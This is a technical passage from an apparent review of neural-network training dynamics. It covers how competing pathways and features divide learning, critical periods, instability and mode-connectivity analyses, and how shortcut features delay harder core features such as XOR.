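At depth 1 there are no other layers to multiply the residual, so both pathways receive the same push and A's lead stays at 0.01. At depth 2 the push on each layer is proportional to the other layer's weight. Both pathways then grow by the same percentage per unit of time, and A stays twice as strong as B. At depth 4 the push passes through three other layers, and the percentage growth rate is proportional to √*K*, so the stronger pathway has the higher rate. A's rate starts 1.4 times as high as B's. By the time A reaches a strength of 1, B is at 0.065 and A's rate is nearly four times as high.

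A then uses up the residual before B has grown much. If the residual stayed constant at 10, A would reach a strength of 10 after 0.34 units of time and B after 0.48. B is not much slower by this measure, but nearly all of its growth would come at the end, and because the residual actually shrinks, nothing is left to learn by then. However large the target, B would never exceed a strength of 0.117.

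A head start doesn't always lead to a monopoly. If A's lead is only 1%, with starting strengths of 0.0101 and 0.01, the result at depth 4 is 5.55 to 4.45. The outcome depends on the lead relative to how far the pathways still have to grow. With starting strengths of 0.0002 and 0.0001, A is again twice as strong as B, but B ends at about 0.001 instead of 0.095 because smaller starting weights give the lead more time to widen.

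The head start can come from random starting weights. Shi and colleagues traced 100 random starting points for a feature with *S* = 10 and found that more of them led to one-sided outcomes as depth increased. They also trained networks with 1,000 units per layer. At depth 2 the pathways shared the features roughly evenly, while at depth 7 each of the strongest features was concentrated in one pathway. The random seed determined which pathway, and different features could go to different pathways. In an infinitely wide network the random differences average out, so the pathways start exactly equal and share every feature equally. At depths above 2, though, this balance is unstable because any difference between the pathways tends to grow.

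The growth law assumes that the layers within a pathway are equally strong. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) analyses two pathways of one hidden neuron each and finds that when the layers are unequal, one pathway can take over even in a network with a single hidden layer. Each pathway has an imbalance, the difference between the squares of its two weights, which training doesn't change. If both pathways start at zero strength, solving the two-layer equations gives final strengths in the same ratio as the imbalances. For example, if A's imbalance is 100 times B's and *S* is 10, A ends at 9.90 and B at 0.10.

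### Blocking a pathway early, midway or late

Kleinman and colleagues deliberately gave pathway A a head start by blocking updates to pathway B for a while. The network still added B's output to A's during the block, so A didn't have to replace what B already contributed and only gained time to learn without competition. In most of these experiments the two pathways began almost equal, so without a block they shared each feature about evenly.

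In the main experiment, each pathway had four layers of weights with 100 units per layer, and training used a constant learning rate of 0.01. The block lasted 150 epochs and started at epoch 0, 400 or 750. After the block at epoch 0, pathway A carried all eight features and B essentially none. After the block at epoch 400, B lacked only the four weakest features, which the network hadn't learned by the time the block began, so in this model each feature has its own critical period. The block at epoch 750 changed nothing, and the pathways shared every feature equally. Numerical solutions of the equations closely matched the trained networks before, during and after the block.

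The early block ended at epoch 150, and the network still hadn't learned the four weakest features at epoch 400. B still lost these features, so their division between the pathways was largely settled at least 250 epochs before the network learned them. In the worked example, too, A's lead is already decisive when the two pathways together account for only 0.3% of the target and the loss has barely moved. Dating the choice by the drop in the loss would therefore place it much too late.

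In another simulation, both pathways started with all their weights at 0.005, and a block of only five epochs in a run of a million was enough for A to learn more of the feature. A block of 10,000 epochs that started at epoch 500,000 had a negligible effect. For depth 4, the growth law gives a final split of 9.43 to 0.57, although A is only about 0.005% stronger than B after five epochs. Such a small lead can decide the split because the two pathways started exactly equal. A random 1% difference between them would have had a far larger effect than the block. A very short intervention can therefore decide the outcome in principle, but in a network with ordinary random weights it would have to outweigh an existing head start.

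Kleinman and colleagues also found the pattern in depth-3 networks with two common types of nonlinear unit, tanh and ReLU. (A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.) In the ReLU networks, however, the block at epoch 400 also had a small effect on features that the network had already partly learned.

### Why nothing undoes the split

The residual multiplies every term in the growth law, so once *K*<sub>a</sub> + *K*<sub>b</sub> equals *S*, the gradient is zero for every weight in both pathways. Any pair of strengths that adds up to 10 fits the data equally well, so a split of 9.905 to 0.095 fits as well as an even one. These pairs form a line of solutions, and gradient descent stops wherever it first reaches that line. SGD noise can't move the weights along it either, because when the network fits every example perfectly, every batch has a gradient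 of zero.

Pathway B hasn't lost its ability to learn. In 1972 R. W. Guillery repeated the experiments on animals with one eye closed, but also damaged a small area of the open eye. The closed eye later took over vision for just that area. Kleinman and colleagues reproduced this in a network of depth 3. They blocked pathway B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented pathway A from carrying the second-strongest feature. After the block, B learned that feature and no other. A had left no residual for the other features, but the residual for this one remained, so B could still learn it despite starting late.

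However, a new residual doesn't necessarily help the weaker pathway. If the target in the worked example later rises from 10 to 12, both pathways start growing again, but with a depth of 4, pathway A initially gains over 1,000 times as much strength as pathway B. Guillery's result depends on the stronger competitor being unable to learn the feature at all.

Weight decay makes the split more lopsided. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, which for a pathway of depth 4 is 4√*K*. The total is 12.6 if one pathway carries the whole feature and 17.9 if two share it equally. At this depth, weight decay therefore favours a single pathway and slowly removes what is left of the weaker one. At depth 2 the penalty is the same in both cases.

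Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that large training steps can have the opposite effect. The growth law assumes infinitely small steps. With real steps of size *η*, each step removes a fraction of the residual equal to *η* times the sum of *D* · *K*<sup>2−2/*D*</sup> over the pathways. If this fraction exceeds 2, the network overshoots the target by more than it had fallen short, and the error grows. For *S* = 10 and depth 4, the sum is about 126 when one pathway carries everything and 89 when two share equally. With step sizes between about 0.016 and 0.022, gradient descent therefore can't settle on a single pathway but can still settle on an even split.

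In Kim and Lee's simulations, the monopoly forms first, just as it does with small steps. The network then starts to oscillate around the target, which gradually shifts strength from the dominant pathway to the other until the network is stable. It can become stable well before the split is even, and steps that are too large disrupt the process. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a two-pathway network with tanh units. Even when one pathway had fewer layers, which small-step training favours, large steps led the deeper pathway to take up part of the feature too.

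So the split is permanent only if the steps are small, as they were in Kleinman and colleagues' simulations, where the learning rate of 0.01 was well below the threshold. This is at most a hint about why resetting the learning rate repaired so much of the blur damage in Pawlak's experiments, because Pawlak measured accuracy, and moving strength between pathways in the linear model doesn't change accuracy.

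### Combining two sources in nonlinear networks

In the linear model, both pathways receive the same input, so the network can perform just as well using only one. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studies networks whose pathways receive different inputs, as two eyes do. It begins with a linear network that has several input sources and one hidden layer. Removing one source temporarily stopped this network from learning to use another, because the shared layer made learning from each source depend on the other. The network later recovered and reached the best solution. A network without a hidden layer learned each source independently from the start.

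They then cut CIFAR-10 images into left and right halves and fed each half into its own copy of the early stages of a ResNet-18. The network added the two results and processed the sum in shared later layers. For the first *N* epochs, the right half was blurred to a quarter of its resolution, and 180 epochs with sharp images followed. To find out which half each unit responded to, Kleinman and colleagues held one half fixed and varied the other. If *V*<sub>L</sub> is the variance of the unit's activity when only the left half varies, and *V*<sub>R</sub> the variance when only the right half does, then

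(*V*<sub>L</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>) / (*V*<sub>L</sub> + *V*<sub>R</sub>)

is 1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, −1 for one that responds only to the right half, and 0 for one that responds equally to both.

After normal training, units in the last layer before the classifier responded about equally to both halves of the image. After a long enough period of blur, they responded only to the left half, even though the right half had been sharp for the last 180 epochs. Accuracy also fell as the period of blur grew longer, and it fell further in deeper networks. But it changed much less than the responses did, since one half of an image is often enough to recognise the object.

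In another experiment, both halves were always sharp, but during the early phase they came from different images. The network had to name the object in one of the two, chosen at random. Each half was still useful by itself, but the two were unrelated. When this phase lasted long enough, nearly every unit responded to only one half. Accuracy fell less than it had with blur.

Combining sources matters more for video, where a single frame shows no movement. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer, a network that can relate any part of its input to any other, to recognise 400 kinds of human action from two frames of a clip. For 20 of the 120 epochs, the two frames came from unrelated clips. This lowered final accuracy by up to 20%, depending on when it happened.

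One proposed remedy is cross-source reconstruction. The network sees both frames with many patches hidden and has to fill them in, which is easier if it uses each frame to work out what is missing from the other. According to the competition account, two sources that predict the same label make each other redundant, but a source remains useful if it helps to reconstruct the other. Networks trained first on reconstruction and then for 20 epochs on action labels were much less sensitive to an early phase of unrelated frames.

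But the comparison also favours reconstruction in other ways. The reconstruction networks trained for 800 epochs, 200 of them with unrelated frames, so they had 600 normal epochs in which to recover, against 100 for the networks trained on labels. The unrelated frames also disrupted them less, because reconstruction uses no labels. With unrelated frames, a label describes only one of the two clips, which misleads a network that learns from labels. Isolating the benefit of reconstruction would require adding it to ordinary training with labels and keeping everything else the same.

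It is also unclear how permanent the changes in these image networks are. Kleinman and colleagues conclude that nonlinear networks can't unlearn their early configuration, whereas linear networks recover. But the blur experiment has the same weakness as the original experiments, because its learning rate shrank by 3% per epoch and the constant-rate check used a rate of only 0.0005. Raising the rate again after the deficit would show whether the units stay one-sided.

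### When the competing features disagree

Most of the theory above concerns which part of a network learns a feature. In the linear model with two identical inputs, the predictions are the same whether A carries half of a feature or nearly all of it. Kleinman and colleagues note this, so they added experiments on filling in missing entries of a matrix, where early training does affect predictions.

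The same mathematics can describe a choice that affects behaviour if each pathway receives a different feature. Suppose that A receives only an object's colour and B only its shape, each coded as +1 or −1, and that the target is +10 for one label and −10 for the other. If colour and shape agree on every training image, the two inputs are numerically identical and the growth law applies unchanged. On a new image where they disagree, the output favours colour by *K*<sub>a</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>. At depth 4, with the starting strengths from the worked example, a head start of 0.01 makes this difference 9.81, so the network follows colour on every such image, almost as decisively as it does on ordinary images. At depth 1 the difference is 0.01, so the network barely favours colour.

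This choice is as permanent as the split between pathways, because again no residual is left. It is no less permanent with cross-entropy, where the residual never quite reaches zero, because the division of strength doesn't depend on the residual. At depth 4, further training therefore only increases A's share. If the training data included conflict examples, the network would learn shape late instead of never, as in the small model with colour and shape, because those examples leave a residual that only shape can remove.

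In real networks, most layers serve many features at once, rather than keeping colour and shape in separate chains. In *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues give evidence that a similar race takes place in a standard ReLU network. They trained a network with 128 hidden units on four examples, each described by three numbers. The label depends on whether the first two numbers have the same sign, so neither is informative without the other. The third number is +Δ for one label and −Δ for the other, so it gives the label by itself. The network can separate the labels with a straight boundary based on the third number or a bent one based on the first two. Both fit the training data perfectly, but they can give different answers on new inputs.

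Jarvis and colleagues worked out how fast a network would learn each solution if it could learn only that one. The real network's loss closely followed that of the faster solution. The straight boundary was faster when Δ was above about 0.82 (the square root of ⅔), and the bent one was faster below that, even though a straight boundary works for any Δ above zero. Neither solution predicts better here, so availability decides which one the network learns. The starting weights were tiny and chosen to favour neither solution. The experiment used only four training examples, but the result suggests that a random head start matters mainly when two features are learned at about the same speed, and that otherwise the faster one gets ahead whatever the seed.

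## When does the outcome of training stop depending on random noise?

In the deep linear networks, the random seed often decided which pathway took over a feature, long before the loss had changed much. Nobody can track the strength of every feature in an ordinary image network, so researchers use a cruder measure of how long into training a different order of the examples can still change the outcome.

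### Instability analysis step by step

The standard method is the instability analysis of Frankle and colleagues, the branching experiment that compares copies by their weights. From step *k*, two copies train to the end with different SGD noise and reach the final weights *W*₁ and *W*₂. Frankle and colleagues average these in 30 evenly spaced proportions and measure the error *E* of each mixture. The instability is the error of the worst mixture minus the mean error of the two copies:

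max<sub>α</sub> *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½(*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂)), with α between 0 and 1.

If the copies misclassify 8% and 9% of the test images and the worst mixture misclassifies 30%, the instability is 21.5 percentage points, so the copies lie in separate regions of low error. Frankle and colleagues call a network stable when its instability is below 2 points.

For copies made at step 0, error along the line between them rose to the level of random guessing, although both copies started from the same weights and became good classifiers. The only exception was LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, whose error rose by less than one point. The larger networks became stable later in training. Two were trained on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

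| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are based on test error. Measured by error on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the points tried.

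Copies made later have less training left in which to drift apart, which might by itself reduce instability. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the length of a full run, restarting the learning rate schedule from the beginning. The results were indistinguishable from those with shorter training. The lost training is a minor concern at the point when ResNet-20 becomes stable, because a copy made at step 2,000 of 63,000 still has 97% of its training ahead. It is a more serious concern for ResNet-50, whose copies miss a fifth of the run, and the control did not cover that network.

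A shrinking learning rate doesn't explain the result either, although it explained much of the lasting damage from blur. ResNet-20 kept its full learning rate of 0.1 until step 32,000, so copies made at step 2,000 trained for another 30,000 steps at that rate and still ended up in the same region.

The network becomes stable about 3% of the way through training, but most of the learning has happened by then. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) reports that a ResNet-20 classifies 55% of test images correctly after the first epoch, or about 400 steps, and nearly 80% after 2,000 steps. Its final accuracy is 91.5%. Since random guessing gives 10%, the network has made about 85% of its total gain by the time it becomes stable. In the linear model, the split was settled when the network had learned almost nothing. One possible reason for the difference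 is that instability analysis tests the whole network at once, so a network counts as stable only when noise can no longer change anything that matters much for the error.

### What the early phase contributes

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos also studied what the network gains from its first steps, using pruning as a test because it is sensitive to changes in the early weights. They trained a ResNet-20 to the end, deleted the 20% of its weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values at an early step *k*, and trained again. Eight rounds of this left 16.8% of the weights. The pruned network matches the full network's accuracy when *k* is at least 500, but ends about three points lower when *k* = 0. Raising *k* beyond 2,000, which is also when the full network becomes stable to noise, brings essentially no further gain. Frankle and colleagues had already found that heavily pruned networks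 reach full accuracy only if they are stable to noise.

The three researchers then altered the early weights before training the thinned network, to see which of their properties mattered.

- **Signs and sizes.** Keeping the signs from step 500 but taking the sizes from step 0 removed the whole benefit. Keeping the sizes and taking the signs from step 0 preserved part of it.
- **Shuffling.** Shuffling the weights within each layer also removed the benefit, even though every layer still had exactly the same collection of values.
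- **Noise.** At step 500, the benefit disappeared once the added noise exceeded half to one times the spread of the starting weights. At step 2,000, the network coped well with noise equal to that spread and kept some of the benefit at twice that level.

Larger alterations generally reduced accuracy more (the correlation was about −0.7), but mixtures of signs and sizes did not fit this pattern well. It seems that the early phase adjusts individual weights to one another, and that no simple statistical summary can replace the result.

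Labels were less important. The researchers first trained networks to tell how many quarter turns each image had been rotated, which requires no labels, and then trained them normally. They could prune these networks just as well, but this took 40 epochs of rotation training, compared with 1.25 epochs of ordinary training. Training on random labels didn't help, and more than 10 epochs of it did harm.

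A network that has never seen the labels can't have found out which feature predicts them. So, by the pruning measure at least, much of what the early phase supplies is a general set of image features rather than a preference for colour or shape. (The features it supplies may still make one of the two more available.)

Pretraining on blurred images with correct labels also worked after 40 epochs, although Achille and colleagues had seen lasting damage from the same blur after about that long. The learning rate may explain the difference, because Frankle, Schwab and Morcos restarted normal training at the full rate after pretraining, much as in Pawlak's resets. Combining blur with rotation failed for ResNet-20 but worked for VGG-13.

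### How small a disturbance is enough?

SGD noise acts at every step, so instability analysis can't show whether one tiny disturbance is enough to change the outcome or whether it takes thousands. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separated the two cases by removing the noise. They trained two copies of a network on the same examples, in the same order and with the same alterations, and the only difference was a single change to one copy's weights at step *k*.

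In one experiment, a ResNet-20 variant was trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At step 0, changing the weights by 0.01% of their starting scale, or changing just one weight, produced a large barrier between the finished copies. By about step 125, 0.5% of the way through training, the same changes had much less effect. From the halfway point on, only a change of about 10% produced any barrier.

Stability therefore grows throughout training, and the onset that Frankle and colleagues measured is roughly the point at which the network becomes stable enough to withstand ordinary SGD noise. Changing the noise should move that point. Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate, and wider, shallower networks all improved stability, while weight decay and the Adam optimiser reduced it. Even a wide, shallow network with a slow initial rise in the learning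 rate was unstable at step 0.

The comparison with a butterfly that changes the weather is loose. In a chaotic system, small differences typically grow exponentially at first, but neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew that way here.

Earlier training on another task (pretraining) usually makes a network more stable, but not always. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on new tasks. On two of five tasks, a version with 2 million steps of pretraining had larger barriers, meaning it was less stable, than versions with 20,000 or 200,000 steps. They also found that longer pretraining could reduce stability in OLMo, a larger language model.

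Changing one weight can hardly alter which feature is easier to extract from an image. Unless two features are almost equally easy to extract, many of the regions that training can reach after such a change probably contain networks that use much the same features, arranged differently. Kwok and colleagues lean toward the opposite view. They found that the larger the barrier between two copies, the more their last-layer activity differed, and they take this as a sign of real differences in function. But neither measurement shows which feature a network follows on conflict examples.

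### Different solutions or the same one renumbered

Two runs in separate regions might have reached the same solution with their hidden units in a different order, since renumbering the units changes a network's weights but not its outputs. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, using VGG-16 networks with different starting weights and noise. At the end of training, they searched for the renumbering that made one network most similar to the other. This renumbering cut the error barrier from about 70 points to between 3 and 8.

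The renumbering found at the end of training also lined up the two runs at every earlier stage. It even worked for copies branched off from either run, provided they branched after stability began at about epoch 5. A remaining barrier of 3 to 8 points would still count as unstable by the 2-point rule, but it is small compared with 70.

Some of what noise determines early in training may therefore be only which unit does which job, as with the two pathways of the linear model. So a network could settle on a region early and still settle on a feature later.

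In Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiments, by contrast, renumbering did not reduce the barriers at all, which they consider further evidence that the copies had learned different functions. However, a suitable renumbering may exist that their search did not find.

Sharma and colleagues make this point about their own method and note that evidence for alignment is still lacking in narrow or deep networks. ResNet-20 has far fewer units per layer than VGG-16.

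Training runs also do not all share one common solution. When Sharma and colleagues aligned two networks to a third, the barrier between the first two remained much higher than when they were aligned directly to each other, although it shrank as the networks became wider. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) presents an algorithm that aligns a collection of networks jointly, so that they can be meaningfully averaged without using any one of them as the reference.

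### Copies that see different images

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, changed the training examples instead of their order. They split a training set at random into two halves with the same mix of classes and trained two copies from the same starting weights, one on each half. Both copies saw the classes in the same order, so the usual SGD noise could not separate them. With batches of 32 images, nearly all the deeper networks had clear barriers between the copies, while fully connected networks with one hidden layer did not.

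Hepburn and colleagues call the difference between the halves a covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs. But two random halves differ only by chance, so this experiment says more about an additional source of noise than about a systematic change in the data. Their own explanation also treats it as noise. They use an estimate of the noise scale in SGD,

*g* = *ε*(*N*/*B* − 1),

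where *ε* is the learning rate, *N* the number of training images and *B* the batch size. For 25,000 images and a learning rate of 0.001, *g* is 0.78 with batches of 32 and 0.02 with batches of 1,024. As this predicts, larger batches or lower learning rates brought the copies back into one region.

A systematic difference in the data was harder to overcome. Hepburn and colleagues gave one copy 20% of the images from half of the classes and 80% of those from the other half, and gave the second copy the rest. ResNets then ended up in separate regions, although they had been stable under different SGD noise when the halves were balanced. The shallowest VGG network remained stable, but deeper ones did not. The data differed from step 0 in all these experiments, so the results don't show how long a network remains sensitive to such differences.

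### Does a shared region mean a shared feature?

The most direct evidence comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues, which compared 100 BERT language models fine-tuned on the same task from the same pretrained weights. Only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the last layer differed. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence that follows from another tends to repeat its words, which makes word overlap a spurious feature. "The lawyer paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the lawyer" share every word, but neither follows from the other. A standard test set called HANS contains many conflict examples of this kind.

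Juneja and colleagues measured the largest rise in loss on any stretch of the line between each pair of models, then used an algorithm to sort the models into two clusters based on these measurements. The algorithm did not use the conflict examples.

| Cluster | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on conflict examples |
|---|---|---|
| 88 models | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| 12 models | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The clusters differ by half a point in ordinary accuracy but by 20 points on the conflict examples, so knowing which region a model occupies helps predict which feature it uses. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored at most about 16% on the conflict examples.

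The larger cluster was far less uniform. Its models' scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, so two models from that cluster could easily differ by as much as the two clusters do on average. A model that always followed word overlap would score 0%, so even the models in this cluster followed it on about 70% of the conflict examples. The clustering also depended on the measure used. Ordinary barrier height, which is closest to what instability analysis uses, predicted behaviour on the conflict examples less well.

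The other tasks provide weaker support. For deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the clusters scored almost the same on conflict examples (0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1). For judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 models shared a region. The remaining model did best on unfamiliar kinds of sentence, but one model is too few to establish a pattern.

Juneja and colleagues also tracked the question models during fine-tuning. In the cluster that generalised worse, some models near the edge drifted towards the other cluster, while those near the centre moved further in. They conclude that the regions trap models and that an early check might predict the final strategy. Fine-tuning lasted only three epochs, though, so the models that stayed might have left with more training.

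The clusters do not always form, either. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters and did better on the conflict examples. The clusters also largely disappeared in BERT when Juneja and colleagues trained the last layer alone before the whole network. This suggests that the randomly initialized last layer helps send models into different regions at the start of fine-tuning.

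A network's behaviour can also change along a path where ordinary loss barely changes. Mixtures of two models that relied heavily on word overlap had a lower loss on the conflict examples than either model. Along curved paths between the clusters, ordinary loss stayed nearly constant while loss on the conflict examples rose and fell considerably. Ordinary loss alone is therefore a poor guide to which feature a network prefers.

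Later image experiments point in the same direction, although they didn't test named features. Kwok and colleagues found that even copies with no barrier between them differed somewhat in their internal activity. Hepburn and colleagues found that pairs of ResNets from one region gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of test images, compared with 10.5% for pairs from different starting weights. However, the networks from one region were mixtures of two trained networks, which are bound to resemble one another, so the comparison probably overstates how much two separately trained networks in one region have in common.

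### Stable to noise but not to new data

An instability analysis keeps the data fixed and compares two copies of a network only with each other, so a stable network can still change its preferred feature if both copies change in the same way.

The small model with one weight for shape and one for colour has a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss. On a straight line between any two settings of the weights, the loss therefore never exceeds the higher of the losses at the two ends. Measured by loss, the model is stable from step 0, but it still follows colour on every conflict example early in training and shape later. If the data changed so that colour became the better predictor, every copy would return to colour.

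The timing differs in real networks as well, where a change in the data can apparently alter the outcome long after a change in the order of the examples no longer does. ResNet-20 becomes stable to noise at about epoch 5 on CIFAR-10. Achille and colleagues blurred the same photographs while training a different network, and the blur did the most harm when it began at around epoch 30. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos also note that these critical periods extend well beyond the early phase they studied.

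## How fast does an easier feature suppress a better one, and can the better one catch up?

A network can also change its preferred feature while the data stay the same. In the small model with colour and shape, the gradient towards shape fell from 500 to 95 once colour accounted for most of the labels. This is a mild case of gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation*, by Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues, analyses the severe case, in which the weaker feature stays weak even at the optimum of the loss. The mild case differs because the data include conflict examples, which the model gets wrong and which keep it from becoming fully confident about the other images. As long as the network gets some of these wrong, some gradient towards the better feature remains, and the network may eventually come to prefer it.

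That model received shape as a ready-made number. Real networks have to build most features out of many inputs, which makes the early disadvantage much larger.

### A shortcut next to an XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses about the simplest core feature that a network must build by combining inputs. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except on a minority fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random. Jarvis and colleagues used a similar task with four examples, but in their task the easy number always equaled the label.

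The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit has a weight for every input and an output weight, and all weights start small and train together. Every step uses a new batch of examples, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise. For each unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked the size of its weight on the third number (the spurious part) and the size of its weights in the direction that helps with XOR (the signal part).

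Training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each unit's weight on the third number takes on the same sign as its output weight, so the unit pushes the output in the direction of the third number whenever it is active. The spurious part then grows exponentially, because a larger input weight makes the output weight grow faster, and vice versa.

The signal part grows by a similar percentage per step, but it gets a much smaller initial push. A unit that is active on every input computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of two numbers can represent XOR, which depends on whether they differ. The unit can therefore learn about XOR only from inputs on which the first two numbers determine whether it is active. Such inputs are rare at the start, because the random numbers usually determine whether the unit is active.

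In the paper's formulas, the push on the spurious part is (½ − λ)*a*, where *a* is the size of the output weight, and the push on the signal part is about 0.35*a* times the probability that the first two numbers decide. With 100 inputs, this probability is about 11% for a typical unit, so at λ = 0.1 the two pushes are 0.4*a* and 0.04*a*. The ratio of the signal's push to the spurious feature's push is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so with 10,000 inputs the signal starts with only a hundredth of the spurious feature's push.

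By the end of this exponential phase, the spurious part outweighs everything else in every unit, and the network follows the third number on almost every input. But the weights are still so small that the outputs are close to zero and the loss has barely changed. Similarly, in deep linear networks, a pathway's lead was decisive before it was visible in the loss.

### Why the signal stays small

The last phase takes up most of the run. Let γ be the size of the network's output on a typical input, and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−γ</sup>) the probability that the network gives to the label it favours. Each training step then changes the spurious weight *w* by roughly

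*η* · *w* · (1 − λ − ψ(γ)),

where *η* is the learning rate. Growth slows as the network's confidence approaches 1 − λ, the same level at which colour stopped growing in the small model.

Meanwhile, two effects slow the learning of the signal. First, the agreeing examples have a residual error of only about e<sup>−γ</sup>, so they contribute less and less gradient. The second effect does not occur in the small model. Each unit's weight on the third number now exceeds its other weights by so much that this number alone determines whether the unit is active. Inputs on which the first two numbers determine this have become exponentially rare. Since a unit can learn XOR only from those inputs, the units that follow the shortcut have nearly lost the ability to learn it.

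LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about log(*d*)/*η* steps, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on agreeing examples and 0% on conflict examples as *d* grows. The number of steps is slightly lower if the starting weights are not quite as small. They chose this length because Margalit Glasgow had shown that a network of this kind needs about that many steps to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. So the shortcut at least delays the core feature past the point when the network would otherwise have learned it.

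The theorem also requires the minority fraction, λ, to be much smaller than 1/log(*d*), so λ must shrink to zero as the number of inputs, *d*, grows. By the end of the run, the probability that the network assigns to anything other than its top label has fallen to about 1/log(*d*). If λ were larger than that, the spurious feature would already have reached its ceiling, and the suppression would have stopped getting stronger. This condition matters only for the last phase, and the head start occurs at any constant λ below one half.

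The theorem also assumes small starting weights, a wide network and very large batches. These assumptions seem to be needed only for the proof, because the phases also appear in small simulations. One simulation used 100 inputs, a batch size of 5,000 and only ten hidden units, whereas the theorem requires a width far greater than (log 100)<sup>5</sup>, which is about 2,000.

The paper's claim that the spurious feature "inevitably dominates" is true of the run that its theorem covers, but the theorem doesn't cover longer training, or a minority fraction that stays at 1% however many inputs there are. In simulations with a larger constant λ, the spurious weights rose above their ceiling and then shrank. Several units picked up the XOR signal around step 500, and with a large enough λ the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

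### How long catching up takes

To estimate the delay, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduced the network to a single idealised unit with a signal part *s* and a spurious part. They assumed the output weight is as large as the spurious part. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so one unit is 20 steps at a rate of 0.05.

Without any signal, the square of the spurious part settles at

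*g* = log((1 − λ)/λ),

where the unit is exactly 1 − λ confident. At that point, as in the small model, the agreeing and the conflict examples contribute equally to the average residual error, λ(1 − λ) each. XOR gives the right answer on both kinds, so its total push is proportional to 2λ(1 − λ). In the example with 1,000 images and λ = 0.05, this expression gives 0.095 per image, which is the familiar 95.

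The signal also benefits from the output weight, whose square is *g*. It therefore grows exponentially at the rate

*R* = 2λ(1 − λ)*g*,

and starting from *s*₀ it draws level with the spurious part after the time

*T* = log(√*g*/*s*₀) / *R*.

From then on the unit's output is correct on conflict examples. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the initial signal is 0.01. Then *g* is log 9, or 2.20, and *R* is 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 · 2.20 = 0.395. The signal has to grow from 0.01 to 1.48, a factor of 148. The logarithm of 148 is 5.0, so this takes 5.0/0.395 = 12.6 units of time. The same calculation for other values gives these catch-up times.

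| Minority fraction λ | Initial signal 0.01 | Initial signal 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.6 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 59 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 404 | 571 |

In practice, the share of conflict examples affects the wait before the switch much more than how far behind the core feature starts. A signal that starts ten times smaller lengthens the wait by less than half. Exponential growth takes the same time to cover each factor of ten, and the smaller start adds only one more factor. The minority fraction changes the growth rate itself. If λ is small, *R* is nearly proportional to λ, apart from the slowly changing factor *g*. Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the wait 4.7 times as long, and the next tenfold cut makes it 6.8 times as long.

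The formula leaves out the time the spurious feature takes to reach its ceiling. If that feature also starts at 0.01, the rise takes about 12.5 units of time at λ = 0.1, so the whole process takes about twice as long as the table shows. At λ = 0.01 the rise takes 11 units, which adds little to the 59 units.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes that one unit learns both features. LaBonte and Muthukumar treated an upper limit on the signal's growth, taken from their proof, as the actual growth. In a real network, a unit dominated by the shortcut barely learns XOR. The simulated networks learned XOR in other units, which had small spurious weights and don't get the boost from a large output weight, so the times in the table may be too short. The formula is better for estimating how the delay depends on λ than for predicting the step at which a given network will switch.

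### Two sets of hidden units

*Complexity Matters* studied the same question with harder features, mainly in experiments. Its inputs are also lists of +1 and −1, but the core and spurious features can each depend on many of them. In one version, both features are parities, which are products of several inputs. A parity of ten inputs is much harder to learn than a parity of four, because changing any one input flips the result. In another version, both are staircases, given by the sign of the sum *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + …, which a network can learn one term at a time.

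Most of the experiments used a network with 100 hidden units and an unlimited supply of new examples. The measure was the number of epochs until the network's answers on balanced data had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, equivalent to 97.5% accuracy. The simpler the spurious feature, the longer this generally took. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay.

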